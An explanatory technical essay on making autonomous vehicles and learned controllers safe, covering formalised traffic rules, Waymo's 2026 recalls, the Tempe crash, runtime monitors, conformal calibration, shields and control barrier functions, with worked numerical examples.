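Much of the specification for a road vehicle already exists as law. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates German motorway rules into temporal logic, drawing on the national traffic code, an international convention and court decisions. It also reports automatic checks of the formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

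The main objection is that traffic law relies on judgement. Henry Prakken's *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017), a case study of Dutch law, finds vague terms, exceptions, conflicts between rules, and provisions that require common sense to apply. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing*, goes further, arguing that driving is social behaviour as much as rule-following. Hogan's example is a "traffic break", in which a police car weaves across all the lanes of a freeway with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it. Human drivers who have never seen one usually stay behind the police car, but a Waymo car tried to pass.

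A company can respond by choosing a limit strict enough to satisfy any reasonable reading of a vague term. German law, for example, requires drivers as a rule to keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. At 100 km/h, the formula for following distance gives 73 m with the values used above, while Germany's schedule of fines for tailgating at that speed starts at gaps below 25 m. A car that keeps 73 m satisfies either reading. This works when a stricter limit doesn't conflict with another rule, but a car that drives very slowly to be safe may break the rule against obstructing others.

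Exceptions are easier to handle, because a ranking can express them. Traffic codes generally put a police officer's instructions above signals and signs, which is already a small rulebook. Exceptions nobody thought of are harder. Developers can add a cautious default for them, such as staying behind any police vehicle that has its lights on and is moving across lanes. That default would have covered the traffic break, but it would not help with the next surprise unless the car could detect that it was in an unfamiliar situation. The objection therefore seems right about traffic law as a whole, but much weaker about the parts that matter most in the last seconds before a crash, which mainly concern distance, speed and right of way.

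### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke a rule that seems to need little interpretation, the rule against driving into roadworks. Waymo describes the early incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form manufacturers use to report a defect. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

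Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. According to the filing, the cars could enter construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The filing does not specify whether the faulty part was a trained network. The repair addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

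The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three cars entered lanes marked closed by cones three days later. According to Rivers, the attempt to pass the police traffic break came a day after three cars drove into a construction zone.

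On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide a week later. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy. Keeping the cars off freeways is another example of narrowing the operating conditions.

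Press reports give different numbers of vehicles for these recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's documents show that this number belongs to the June recall, and a similar number, 3,791, to the recall over flooded roads:

| Recall | Vehicles | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May (26E026) | 3,791 | separate defect |
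| Construction zones, June (26E035) | 3,871 | fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving |
| Closed lanes, November (26E086) | 4,488 | fifth- and sixth-generation systems |

The November recall for manual traffic control also appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles. The rise from June to November partly reflects the wider scope, so it does not measure how fast the fleet grew.

### Failures of ranking and failures of recognition

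A car can enter a closed lane because it did not detect the closure, or because it detected the closure but ranked something else higher. The first fault has to be fixed in the car's perception, and the second in how it ranks its priorities.

In its filing, Waymo attributes the Phoenix incidents to the cars' failure to recognise the closure signs. For the seven Bay Area cars, it lists both causes, joined by "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell which applied to which car. The filing for the November closed-lane recall, which Wilkins quotes, describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This suggests that the problem was at least partly recognition, five months after a repair that was supposed to improve it.

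Engineers with access to the logs could identify the cause of each incident by replaying it with the closure marked correctly in the planning software's input. If the simulated car still enters the lane, the ranking is wrong. If it stays out, the original car failed to recognise the closure.

Uncertainty makes the two harder to tell apart. Suppose the perception software gives a 20% chance that a lane is closed, and the planner treats any lane with less than a 50% chance of closure as open. If the car enters and the lane is closed, the threshold is at fault. Lowering the threshold to 1% would make the car avoid many open lanes. A response that grows with the chance of a closure is better. The June repair took this approach by slowing cars that might be in a construction zone. Slowing from 25 to 15 m/s, for instance, cuts the example car's stopping distance from 52 m to 19 m.

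A specification cannot by itself correct poor recognition. Checking the formula `always (not in_closed_lane)` is reliable only if the signal `in_closed_lane` is accurate. If the car's own software supplies that signal and fails to detect the cones, the log will show no violations even when the car drives in the closed lane. Investigators need a separate source for the signal, such as the road authority's closure records or people labelling the video.

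The recall for manual traffic control concerns how long an instruction lasts. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. The ranking is clear in such a case, because the officer outranks the signals, and the car had recognised the officer at first. A specification also has to state that an order to stop remains in force when the officer is out of sight, which is what "until" expresses:

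always (officer_stop → (stopped until[0,120] (officer_go or remote_release)))

The time bound covers cases where the officer has left without waving the car on. The car then has up to two minutes to get a release from a remote assistant, which is long enough for a person to look at the junction.

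## Building monitors that detect trouble in time

A rule such as the two-minute limit on waiting for an officer has no effect unless a component called a runtime monitor checks it while the car is driving. The monitor's warnings must come early enough to act on, and false alarms must be rare, or the car will keep stopping unnecessarily.

### Fixed limits on measured quantities

The simplest monitor compares a measurement with a limit on every cycle. Such monitors need little computation and are easy to test, but they can raise the alarm too late if they measure the wrong quantity. One common choice is time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. With a limit of 1.5 s and the example car travelling at 10 m/s, the monitor raises the alarm 15 m from the obstacle, and the car needs only 8.3 m to stop. At 20 m/s the alarm comes at 30 m, but the car needs 33.3 m to stop.

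A better quantity is the braking needed to stop in time, v²/(2 × gap), because it accounts for how stopping distance grows with speed. If the monitor warns when this reaches 5 m/s², the car at 20 m/s gets its warning when the gap is 40 m. It then has 6.7 m, or a third of a second, before it must brake at its guaranteed 6 m/s².

A fixed limit responds only to current sensor readings, so it misses obstacles the sensors fail to detect and warns late about a car that is about to cut in.

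### Checking formulas during operation

A formula in signal temporal logic covers a stretch of time, so a monitor often has to judge it before all the data are in. *mstlo* (2026) describes a tool that offers several kinds of verdict. It can give a delayed verdict once the whole time window has passed, or an early one as soon as no later data could change the answer. It can also report an interval that contains every value the robustness (the margin by which the record satisfies the formula) could still take.

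Suppose the rule is always[0,60] (gap ≥ 5), and the smallest gap so far is 6.5 m. The final robustness must then lie in the interval from −5 m, if the gap shrinks to zero, to 1.5 m. If the next reading is 4.5 m, the upper end drops to −0.5 m and the violation is certain. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and colleagues proposed these intervals, and according to *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), their algorithm updates them efficiently as data arrive.

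By then, the car has already broken the rule. The alarm comes early only if the rule includes a margin, such as requiring the gap to exceed the stopping distance. Deadlines have a similar problem. If the car must stop within 10 s of a fault, a monitor that checks only the formula must wait the full 10 s to confirm a violation. But the car needs 3.3 s to stop from 20 m/s, so if it is still going that fast after 6.7 s, it can no longer meet the deadline.

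Formulas are good at catching errors of sequence and timing, as well as commands that break a rule without causing a collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested such a monitor on faulty high-level commands, such as ones that could send the car into a restricted zone. In a simulated pilot study, a network trained by reinforcement learning chose target lanes and speeds. Adding the mission-level monitor raised fault detection from zero to 89% and mission success from 28% to 75%. With only 36 runs per method, the detection rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

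A monitor of this kind misses whatever the formula leaves out, and errors in its input signals can make its verdicts wrong. Some systems work directly from camera images, so they have no measured gap or speed to put into a formula. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) instead applies formulas to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from each image. Two scenes can have similar embeddings but differ in the detail that matters, so the study compares its monitors' verdicts with those of monitors that have access to the true state.

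### Predicting reachable states

A system can be within all its limits and already be unable to avoid failure. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. To catch such cases in time, a monitor can compute which states the system and its surroundings could reach over the next few seconds. It raises an alarm if some of those states are dangerous and little time is left to avoid them.

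Suppose a pedestrian is standing 3 m from the lane and could walk at up to 2 m/s. The pedestrian could be in the lane in 1.5 s, while the car, 50 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, would arrive in 2.5 s. A worst-case monitor raises the alarm now, while the car can still travel 16.7 m before it must brake. A monitor that assumes everyone will continue their current motion predicts that the pedestrian will stay put, so it raises no alarm.

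The worst-case monitor warns earlier, but on a city street it would raise the alarm for almost everyone on the pavement. Engineers therefore assume some limits on how people behave, and the monitor will miss anyone who exceeds them. The prediction also depends on the model of the vehicle, so the alarm comes too late if the road is more slippery than in the model.

Prediction can also check whether a vehicle will complete its task. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a monitor to check at each step whether Autoware, an open-source driving system, can still reach its next waypoint. The study ran 163 simulated driving tasks and measured how often the monitor was correct on the stretches where the vehicle reached the waypoint.

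### How often geometric warnings come too late

In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) measured how well limits and simple predictions work when traffic conflicts develop quickly. They simulated a small model car crossing the paths of six other vehicles at about 3 m/s. Their 15 geometric detectors used time to collision, required braking, and the clearance predicted if every vehicle kept its current speed and direction. They tuned the detectors to raise false alarms in at most 10% of harmless scenarios. A warning counted only if it came at least 0.1 s before the last moment when braking could avoid the crash.

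Of 2,000 test scenarios, 309 ended in a collision that braking could still have prevented after the scenario began. The 15 detectors together warned in time of 146 of these collisions, or 47%. A different signal, taken from the car's controller, warned in time of 213, or 69%. The controller plans by solving an optimisation problem at every step, with a constraint to keep clear of each other vehicle. The signal is how much each constraint worsens the plan, which the solver also computes. It rises when escape becomes difficult, even if the distance to the other vehicle is the same.

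The two approaches caught partly different collisions, and together they covered 75%. That figure may come with more false alarms, because Chahine and colleagues did not tune the combination to the same 10% limit. Both approaches were too late in the remaining 78 collisions, though the better alarm typically missed the deadline by only 0.05 s. Measurement delays did much more damage. When every measurement arrived 100 ms late, preventable collisions rose from 309 to 969.

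Chahine and colleagues also reran the 85 collisions that only the new signal had detected in time, this time applying full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them. They have not yet compared this with braking at moments when there was no alarm, so some of the benefit might come from braking itself. The controller in these tests was not learned. A neural policy does not solve an optimisation problem with explicit constraints, so the signal would have to come from elsewhere in the system, such as a safety filter.

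The deadline makes this a stricter test than average detection time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can achieve a short detection time by raising the alarm immediately on every run. It would flag every failure but also every success, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag) would be only 50%.

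### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The monitors described so far all need someone to specify what is dangerous. Another kind measures how far the current input is from the training data. It converts each camera image to an embedding, finds the most similar embeddings from training, and raises the alarm if these are too far away. It can warn before the car has done anything wrong, and it can warn about conditions that nobody thought to list.

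However, a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms and miss real failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) tested robots trained by imitation, one of which had seen only white and grey towels in training. Given something else, it usually failed but sometimes succeeded, so an alarm on such a run may be false. A network can also misread an ordinary scene with high confidence, and the monitor would miss this error because the input is familiar.

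Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, because otherwise later components treat a doubtful label as a fact. The rest of the system then has to respond cautiously to an "unknown".

### Cross-checks between sensors

A sensor can be wrong even when its readings look normal, and one way to detect this is to compare it with another sensor. Suppose the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, puts an obstacle at 40 m with a typical error of 0.5 m, and the camera puts it at 48 m with a typical error of 3 m. If the errors are independent, the two readings should typically differ by about √(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04 m. They actually differ by 8 m, more than two and a half times that. One such difference may be chance, but if it persists for several cycles, one of the sensors is probably wrong.

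A monitor in a self-driving car can compare readings from different sensors and warn as soon as they diverge, which may be well before the car moves dangerously. With two sensors, the monitor can't tell which one is at fault, but a third can often show which. The comparison misses errors that the sensors share, for example when fog affects both the camera and the lidar.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft that steers along a runway using a neural network and a camera. The monitor checks temporal-logic formulas on signals from the network, the navigation system and the aircraft. None of these signals gives the true position, so the monitor has to rely on whether they are consistent with each other. The designers tested two networks in a flight simulator and found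 that the networks made errors in different regions, which is a reason to have the monitor switch between them.

### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

An unfamiliarity score has no natural unit, so engineers need some way to decide how high is too high. Many recent studies use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from successful runs. In its simplest form, it works like this:

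1. Run the policy n times without failure and write down the highest score in each run.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the others, and only the top five are above the threshold. The chance that the run triggers any false alarm is therefore at most 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for its robot policy monitor. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, even if the monitor is poor.

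A monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead calibrates the miss rate, using states in which a person judged that the robot had gone wrong. This requires examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect on a real car. Setting a lower miss rate also tends to produce more false alarms.

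Setting the threshold from the highest score of each run can make the monitor slow to respond, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach simple but conservative. Scores often rise and fall in a regular pattern during a task, so a threshold high enough for the hardest moment is too high for the easy ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run, while keeping the same kind of limit on false alarms per run.

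The exact calculation matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs and α = 5%, the rule above picks the 20th score. A common shortcut leaves out the "+ 1" and picks the 19th, which can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 2 in 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected threshold, so it describes its error level as approximate.

### Why the guarantee weakens when conditions change

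The argument about positions works only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. If engineers calibrate on dry roads and the car then drives in snow, every score may rise, and a nominal 5% false-alarm rate could become 50%. Engineers can at least notice the extra alarms. A change that makes failures look more ordinary is worse, because the monitor then misses them. Retraining the policy can also change the scores, so engineers should recalibrate after each update.

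One remedy is to add a safety margin for changes in the data. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) predicts the robustness of a formula and adjusts the calibration to allow for a limited shift between the calibration data and the data in use. Someone has to decide how large a shift to allow for, and a larger allowance makes the monitor more cautious. Conformal calibration is therefore more convincing in well-defined operating conditions than in the unfamiliar situations that are often the reason for building a monitor.

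### The false-alarm sum

A false-alarm rate that sounds tiny per check can still produce many false alarms a day. A vehicle monitor that makes 10 checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 1 check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, each vehicle has one about every 2.8 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles has 360 an hour. Reducing this to one false alarm per vehicle every 1,000 hours would require a rate of 1 in 36 million checks.

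It matters whether a false-alarm rate applies to each moment or to a whole run. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results for both kinds of calibration, each at 10%. Even a per-run limit may allow too many false alarms. If a run is a 20-minute trip, 1,000 cars driving continuously make 3,000 trips an hour, and a 5% rate allows 150 false alarms in that time. A limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving would mean one in 3,000 trips, and conformal calibration would need at least 2,999 successful trips to set a threshold for that rate.

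Successive checks are not independent, because the scene barely changes in a tenth of a second. False alarms therefore come in bursts, though their average number stays the same. If a false alarm typically lasts for 20 checks, or 2 s, each car's 0.36 false alarms an hour amount to one burst about every 56 hours, and the fleet has 18 bursts an hour instead of 360 separate alarms. Low sun or heavy rain can also affect many cars at once, so a large share of a day's alarms may come within the same hour, as the requests to remote assistants did in San Francisco.

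Monitors often suppress false alarms by waiting until several checks in a row agree. Requiring six in a row would practically eliminate false alarms if the checks were independent, but a burst of 20 mistaken checks still passes the test. The requirement also delays every real alarm by half a second, in which a car moving at 20 m/s covers another 10 m.

### Accumulating evidence over time

Some monitors add up weak evidence instead of judging each reading separately. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that measures danger. If the certificate is correct, B does not rise on average from one step to the next, and its starting value limits the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. A learned B may be wrong, or conditions may have changed since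 it was trained.

The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

1 + λ × (increase in B)

where λ sets how strongly it reacts. If the certificate is correct, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α during a run is at most α. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor raises the alarm at 100. It can check the score at every step without using up this allowance, and it needs no calibration runs. An isolated jump in B has little lasting effect, while a steady rise compounds.

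The score takes time to compound. If each step multiplies it by about 1.1, it passes 100 after 49 steps, or 4.9 seconds at 10 steps a second. At 1.01 per step, it takes 463 steps, or 46 seconds. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which tests monitors for certificates of this type, reports that when the error was small, it took thousands of observations for half of the runs to raise an alarm. At 10 a second, 5,000 observations take more than eight minutes.

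Such a monitor is good at detecting when worn brakes or a new load have made the certificate unreliable, but it is too slow to respond to a pedestrian in the road. Cao and colleagues note that it detects evidence against the certificate and does not directly predict danger. They also connected the monitor to a preset intervention for a robot policy that takes images and language as input. This reduced unsafe runs, and the extra computation took only 0.43 ms per step.

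### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the car's interpretation of the scene moment by moment:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
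|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
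| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; the car starts a 1 s delay |
| 0.2 | bicycle | the delay ends; the car sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving towards the car's lane. It also assumed that objects classified as "other" were stationary, so it treated them as harmless unless they were directly in the car's way. A monitor that kept the positions when the classification changed could have detected the movement much sooner.

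The 1 s delay was meant to suppress false alarms. The software held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. NTSB found that the operator had been looking down towards a phone, and named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

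The recorded speeds suggest that braking could have prevented the crash until roughly 1.5 s before impact, when the car was about 28 m away and needed about 27 m to stop at the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s². The sensors had first detected the pedestrian about 4 s earlier. Even at 1.2 s before impact, full braking would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached full force immediately. But the system was not designed to brake fully just to make a collision less severe.

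The object classifier was probably a trained network, but the decisions to discard the positions and to delay braking were part of the surrounding design. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which could have been a separate check. After the crash, Uber made these available again during automated driving. It also changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changed and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision was unavoidable.

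### The flooded road in San Antonio

The alarm in Tempe came too late, but a Waymo car in San Antonio detected a hazard in time to slow down and still kept driving. On 20 April 2026, the unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Nobody was hurt.

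The filing describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. It gives no technical cause, so it is unclear whether the decision to continue came from a trained network. A better flood detector would not have helped unless it also changed the car's response. As with a suspected construction zone, slowing down is sensible while the hazard is uncertain. But the specification must also require the car to stop before it reaches the water unless it has confirmed by then that the road is passable.

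Waymo's interim remedy, tighter weather limits, works only if the company learns of a flood risk early enough. On 20 May, storms flooded roads in Atlanta. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the flooding began before the authorities sent a flash flood advisory. An AJC videographer was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta and that its San Antonio service had already been paused since late April. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

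## Correcting unsafe commands with shields and safety filters

In San Antonio, the Waymo car detected the water but did not stop. Shields and safety filters act on the command itself, checking it against a model of the physical system on every cycle. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that when this check is separate from the main controller, verifying it does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification each time they retrain the controller. But the safety guarantee applies to the model, and it holds for the real system only as far as the model matches it.

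### Building a shield

Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for conventional digital systems in 2015. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted them to learned controllers. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least 3 s to limit wear. A learned controller operates the valve and tries to save energy. Engineers build the shield in five steps:

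1. They model the system with finitely many states and list, for each state and action, every state that could come next. The model can leave out anything that does not affect safety, such as the tank's energy use.
2. They turn the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of whatever the rules require it to remember. For the valve, it counts the seconds since the last switch. One of its states means that a rule has been broken.
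3. They combine the model and the automaton into a game. The controller picks actions, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, and the controller loses if a rule is ever broken. The game for the tank has 602 states.
4. They solve the game backwards. They mark the states with a broken rule as lost, then every state in which each available action could lead to a lost state, and repeat this until no new states turn up. The remaining states form the winning region.
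5. In each winning state, they keep only the actions that stay in the winning region whatever the environment does.

The finished shield acts well before a rule would be broken. It does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must stay open for 3 s once opened, and 6 litres could flow in during that time while nothing flows out. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain after the valve closes.

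### A drone next to a building

A small invented grid shows the backward calculation in full. A drone flies one cell north or east per turn, and after each move the wind may push it one cell further east. Column 4 contains a building. The drone is safe once it reaches the landing strip in row D. The table gives the moves that the shield permits in each cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
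|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row D | landing strip | landing strip | landing strip | landing strip |
| Row C | north, east | north | north | building |
| Row B | north | north | none | building |
| Row A | north | none | none | building |

In A3 and B3, flying east hits the building, and so does flying north if the wind blows, so both cells are lost even though they are empty. In the next round, A2 is lost because flying east could end in the building and flying north could end in B3. No other cell loses its last safe move, so the calculation stops.

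The shield therefore blocks a move east from A1, even though that move hits nothing, because it would put the drone in A2 or A3.

### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. If the drone is in C1, the list is north and east. A post-shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the drone is in B1 and the policy chooses east, the post-shield replaces it with north.

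*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. The policy can then choose the best of the safe actions for its task. A post-shield works even with a policy that nobody can modify, but the action it substitutes may be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the policy rank several actions, so the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

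Their experiments were small by today's standards. Computing a shield took at most 2 seconds in the grid worlds, the water tank and a simulated car driving around a block. The car with a shield never hit a wall and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules without changing the score.

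### Absolute and probabilistic shields

The drone's shield guards against every possible gust, regardless of how likely it is, so a gust that comes once a year restricts the drone as much as one that comes every minute. Sometimes no action is safe against every possibility, so an absolute shield cannot be built. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the risk of a violation stays below a limit. It usually calculates the risk over a fixed number of steps, because even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty over unlimited time.

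Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that faced a 5% chance of a gust at each step. Their shields limited the risk over 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer crashes in training, but the 0% shield forced the drone to take a long route around a building. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with the 3% and 5% shields than with the 0% shield or no shield.

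Limiting the risk of each decision does not necessarily limit the total risk. In another example by Könighofer and colleagues, a system takes four steps, and at each it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk of failure. The specification allows a total risk of 10%. A common type of shield permits the risky action whenever the system could still meet the limit by acting safely from then on. The shield therefore permits the risky action at every step, and a policy that always takes it fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

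*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no probabilistic shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin flip leads to one of two situations, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the specification allows failure half the time. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one situation meets the specification, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the situation that occurs, so it cannot distinguish between these policies.

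Their own shields work from a record of earlier choices. They permit a new risky choice only if the worst policy that uses all the permitted choices would still meet the limit. The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone with a policy that ignored safety and a limit of 20% on the chance of failure:

| Shield | Chance of failure | Share of actions allowed | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
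| None | 24% | all | not applicable |
| Absolute | 0% | 21% | 2,700 |
| Limit on the risk added by each action | 24% | all | 2,600 |
| Built beforehand from a record | 20% | 66% | 1,600 |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% | 700 |

The shield that limited each action separately never intervened, and the drone exceeded the limit just as it would have without a shield. The slowest of the other shields took only about 1.4 ms per check on average, which would be fast enough for a car that issues a command every 100 ms if no single check took much longer. None of the shields used more than 500 MB of extra memory.

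A 20% limit is useful for comparing methods but would be far too high for a real vehicle. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are more cautious about driving, because a statistical model can easily miss rare, extreme events.

### Control barrier functions

For commands such as braking, which can take any value in a range, many safety filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires

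dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that engineers choose. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

For the car and the stationary obstacle, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the guaranteed braking of 6 m/s². Let a be the commanded acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so

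dh/dt = −v − (v/b)·a

Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The filter sends the policy's request if it meets this limit, and otherwise sends the closest value that does. At d = 50 m and v = 20 m/s, h is 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 m. Suppose the policy requests an acceleration of 1 m/s²:

| α (per second) | Limit on a | Command sent | Distance at which braking starts when cruising at 20 m/s |
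|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² | 53.3 m |
| 2 | +4 m/s² | +1 m/s² | 43.3 m |
| 10 | +44 m/s² | +1 m/s² | 35.3 m |

With α = 1 the car brakes gently, while with α = 2 the request passes unchanged. If the model is exact and the brakes respond at once, the car stops in time with either setting. For a car at constant speed, the filter starts braking 1/α seconds before the last possible moment, so a smaller α makes it intervene earlier. This gives smoother braking and more room for anything the model has left out, but it also overrides more harmless commands.

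### Filters that plan or compute ahead

On every cycle, a predictive safety filter checks whether a command leaves an escape plan, which is a sequence of further commands that would keep the system within its limits and bring it to a state where it can safely remain, such as standstill. If a plan exists, the filter passes the command. If not, it looks for the command closest to the original that leaves one. It also stores the last valid plan, which it can follow if the next search fails.

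In the example, the plan could be to accelerate at 1 m/s² for 0.1 s and then brake fully. The car would need 2.0 + 33.7 = 35.7 m to stop, which is less than 50 m, so the request passes. The drawback is the computation needed on every cycle, which grows with the complexity of the system and the length of the plan.

Reachability-based filters rely mostly on computation done in advance. Engineers compute the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some control strategy can avoid failure even under the worst disturbances in the model. In the ideal case described by Hsu and colleagues, the filter changes a command only if the command would take the system out of this set. For the car on a straight road, the set is h ≥ 0, so the filter does nothing until the car is 33.3 m from the obstacle and then brakes fully. This leaves the policy the most freedom but makes the ride uncomfortable.

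A slight correction now may avoid several large ones later, so changing each command as little as possible does not always keep the total change small. Autenrieb and Spiller (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, trained a network to estimate how much correction would be needed later and added the estimate to a barrier filter. This roughly halved the total correction across 100 new starting positions in a simulated collision-avoidance task. The modified filter also needed less computation while running than the predictive filter they tested. It still enforced the original barrier condition, so a bad estimate could make the corrections larger but not remove the safety guarantee.

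### When the model is wrong

Suppose a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 m/s², but the filter is still set for 6 m/s². The car now needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. When it is 50 m from the obstacle at that speed, the filter lets it accelerate if α = 2 and makes it brake at only 1 m/s² if α = 1. In both cases the car hits the obstacle, even though the filter worked as designed.

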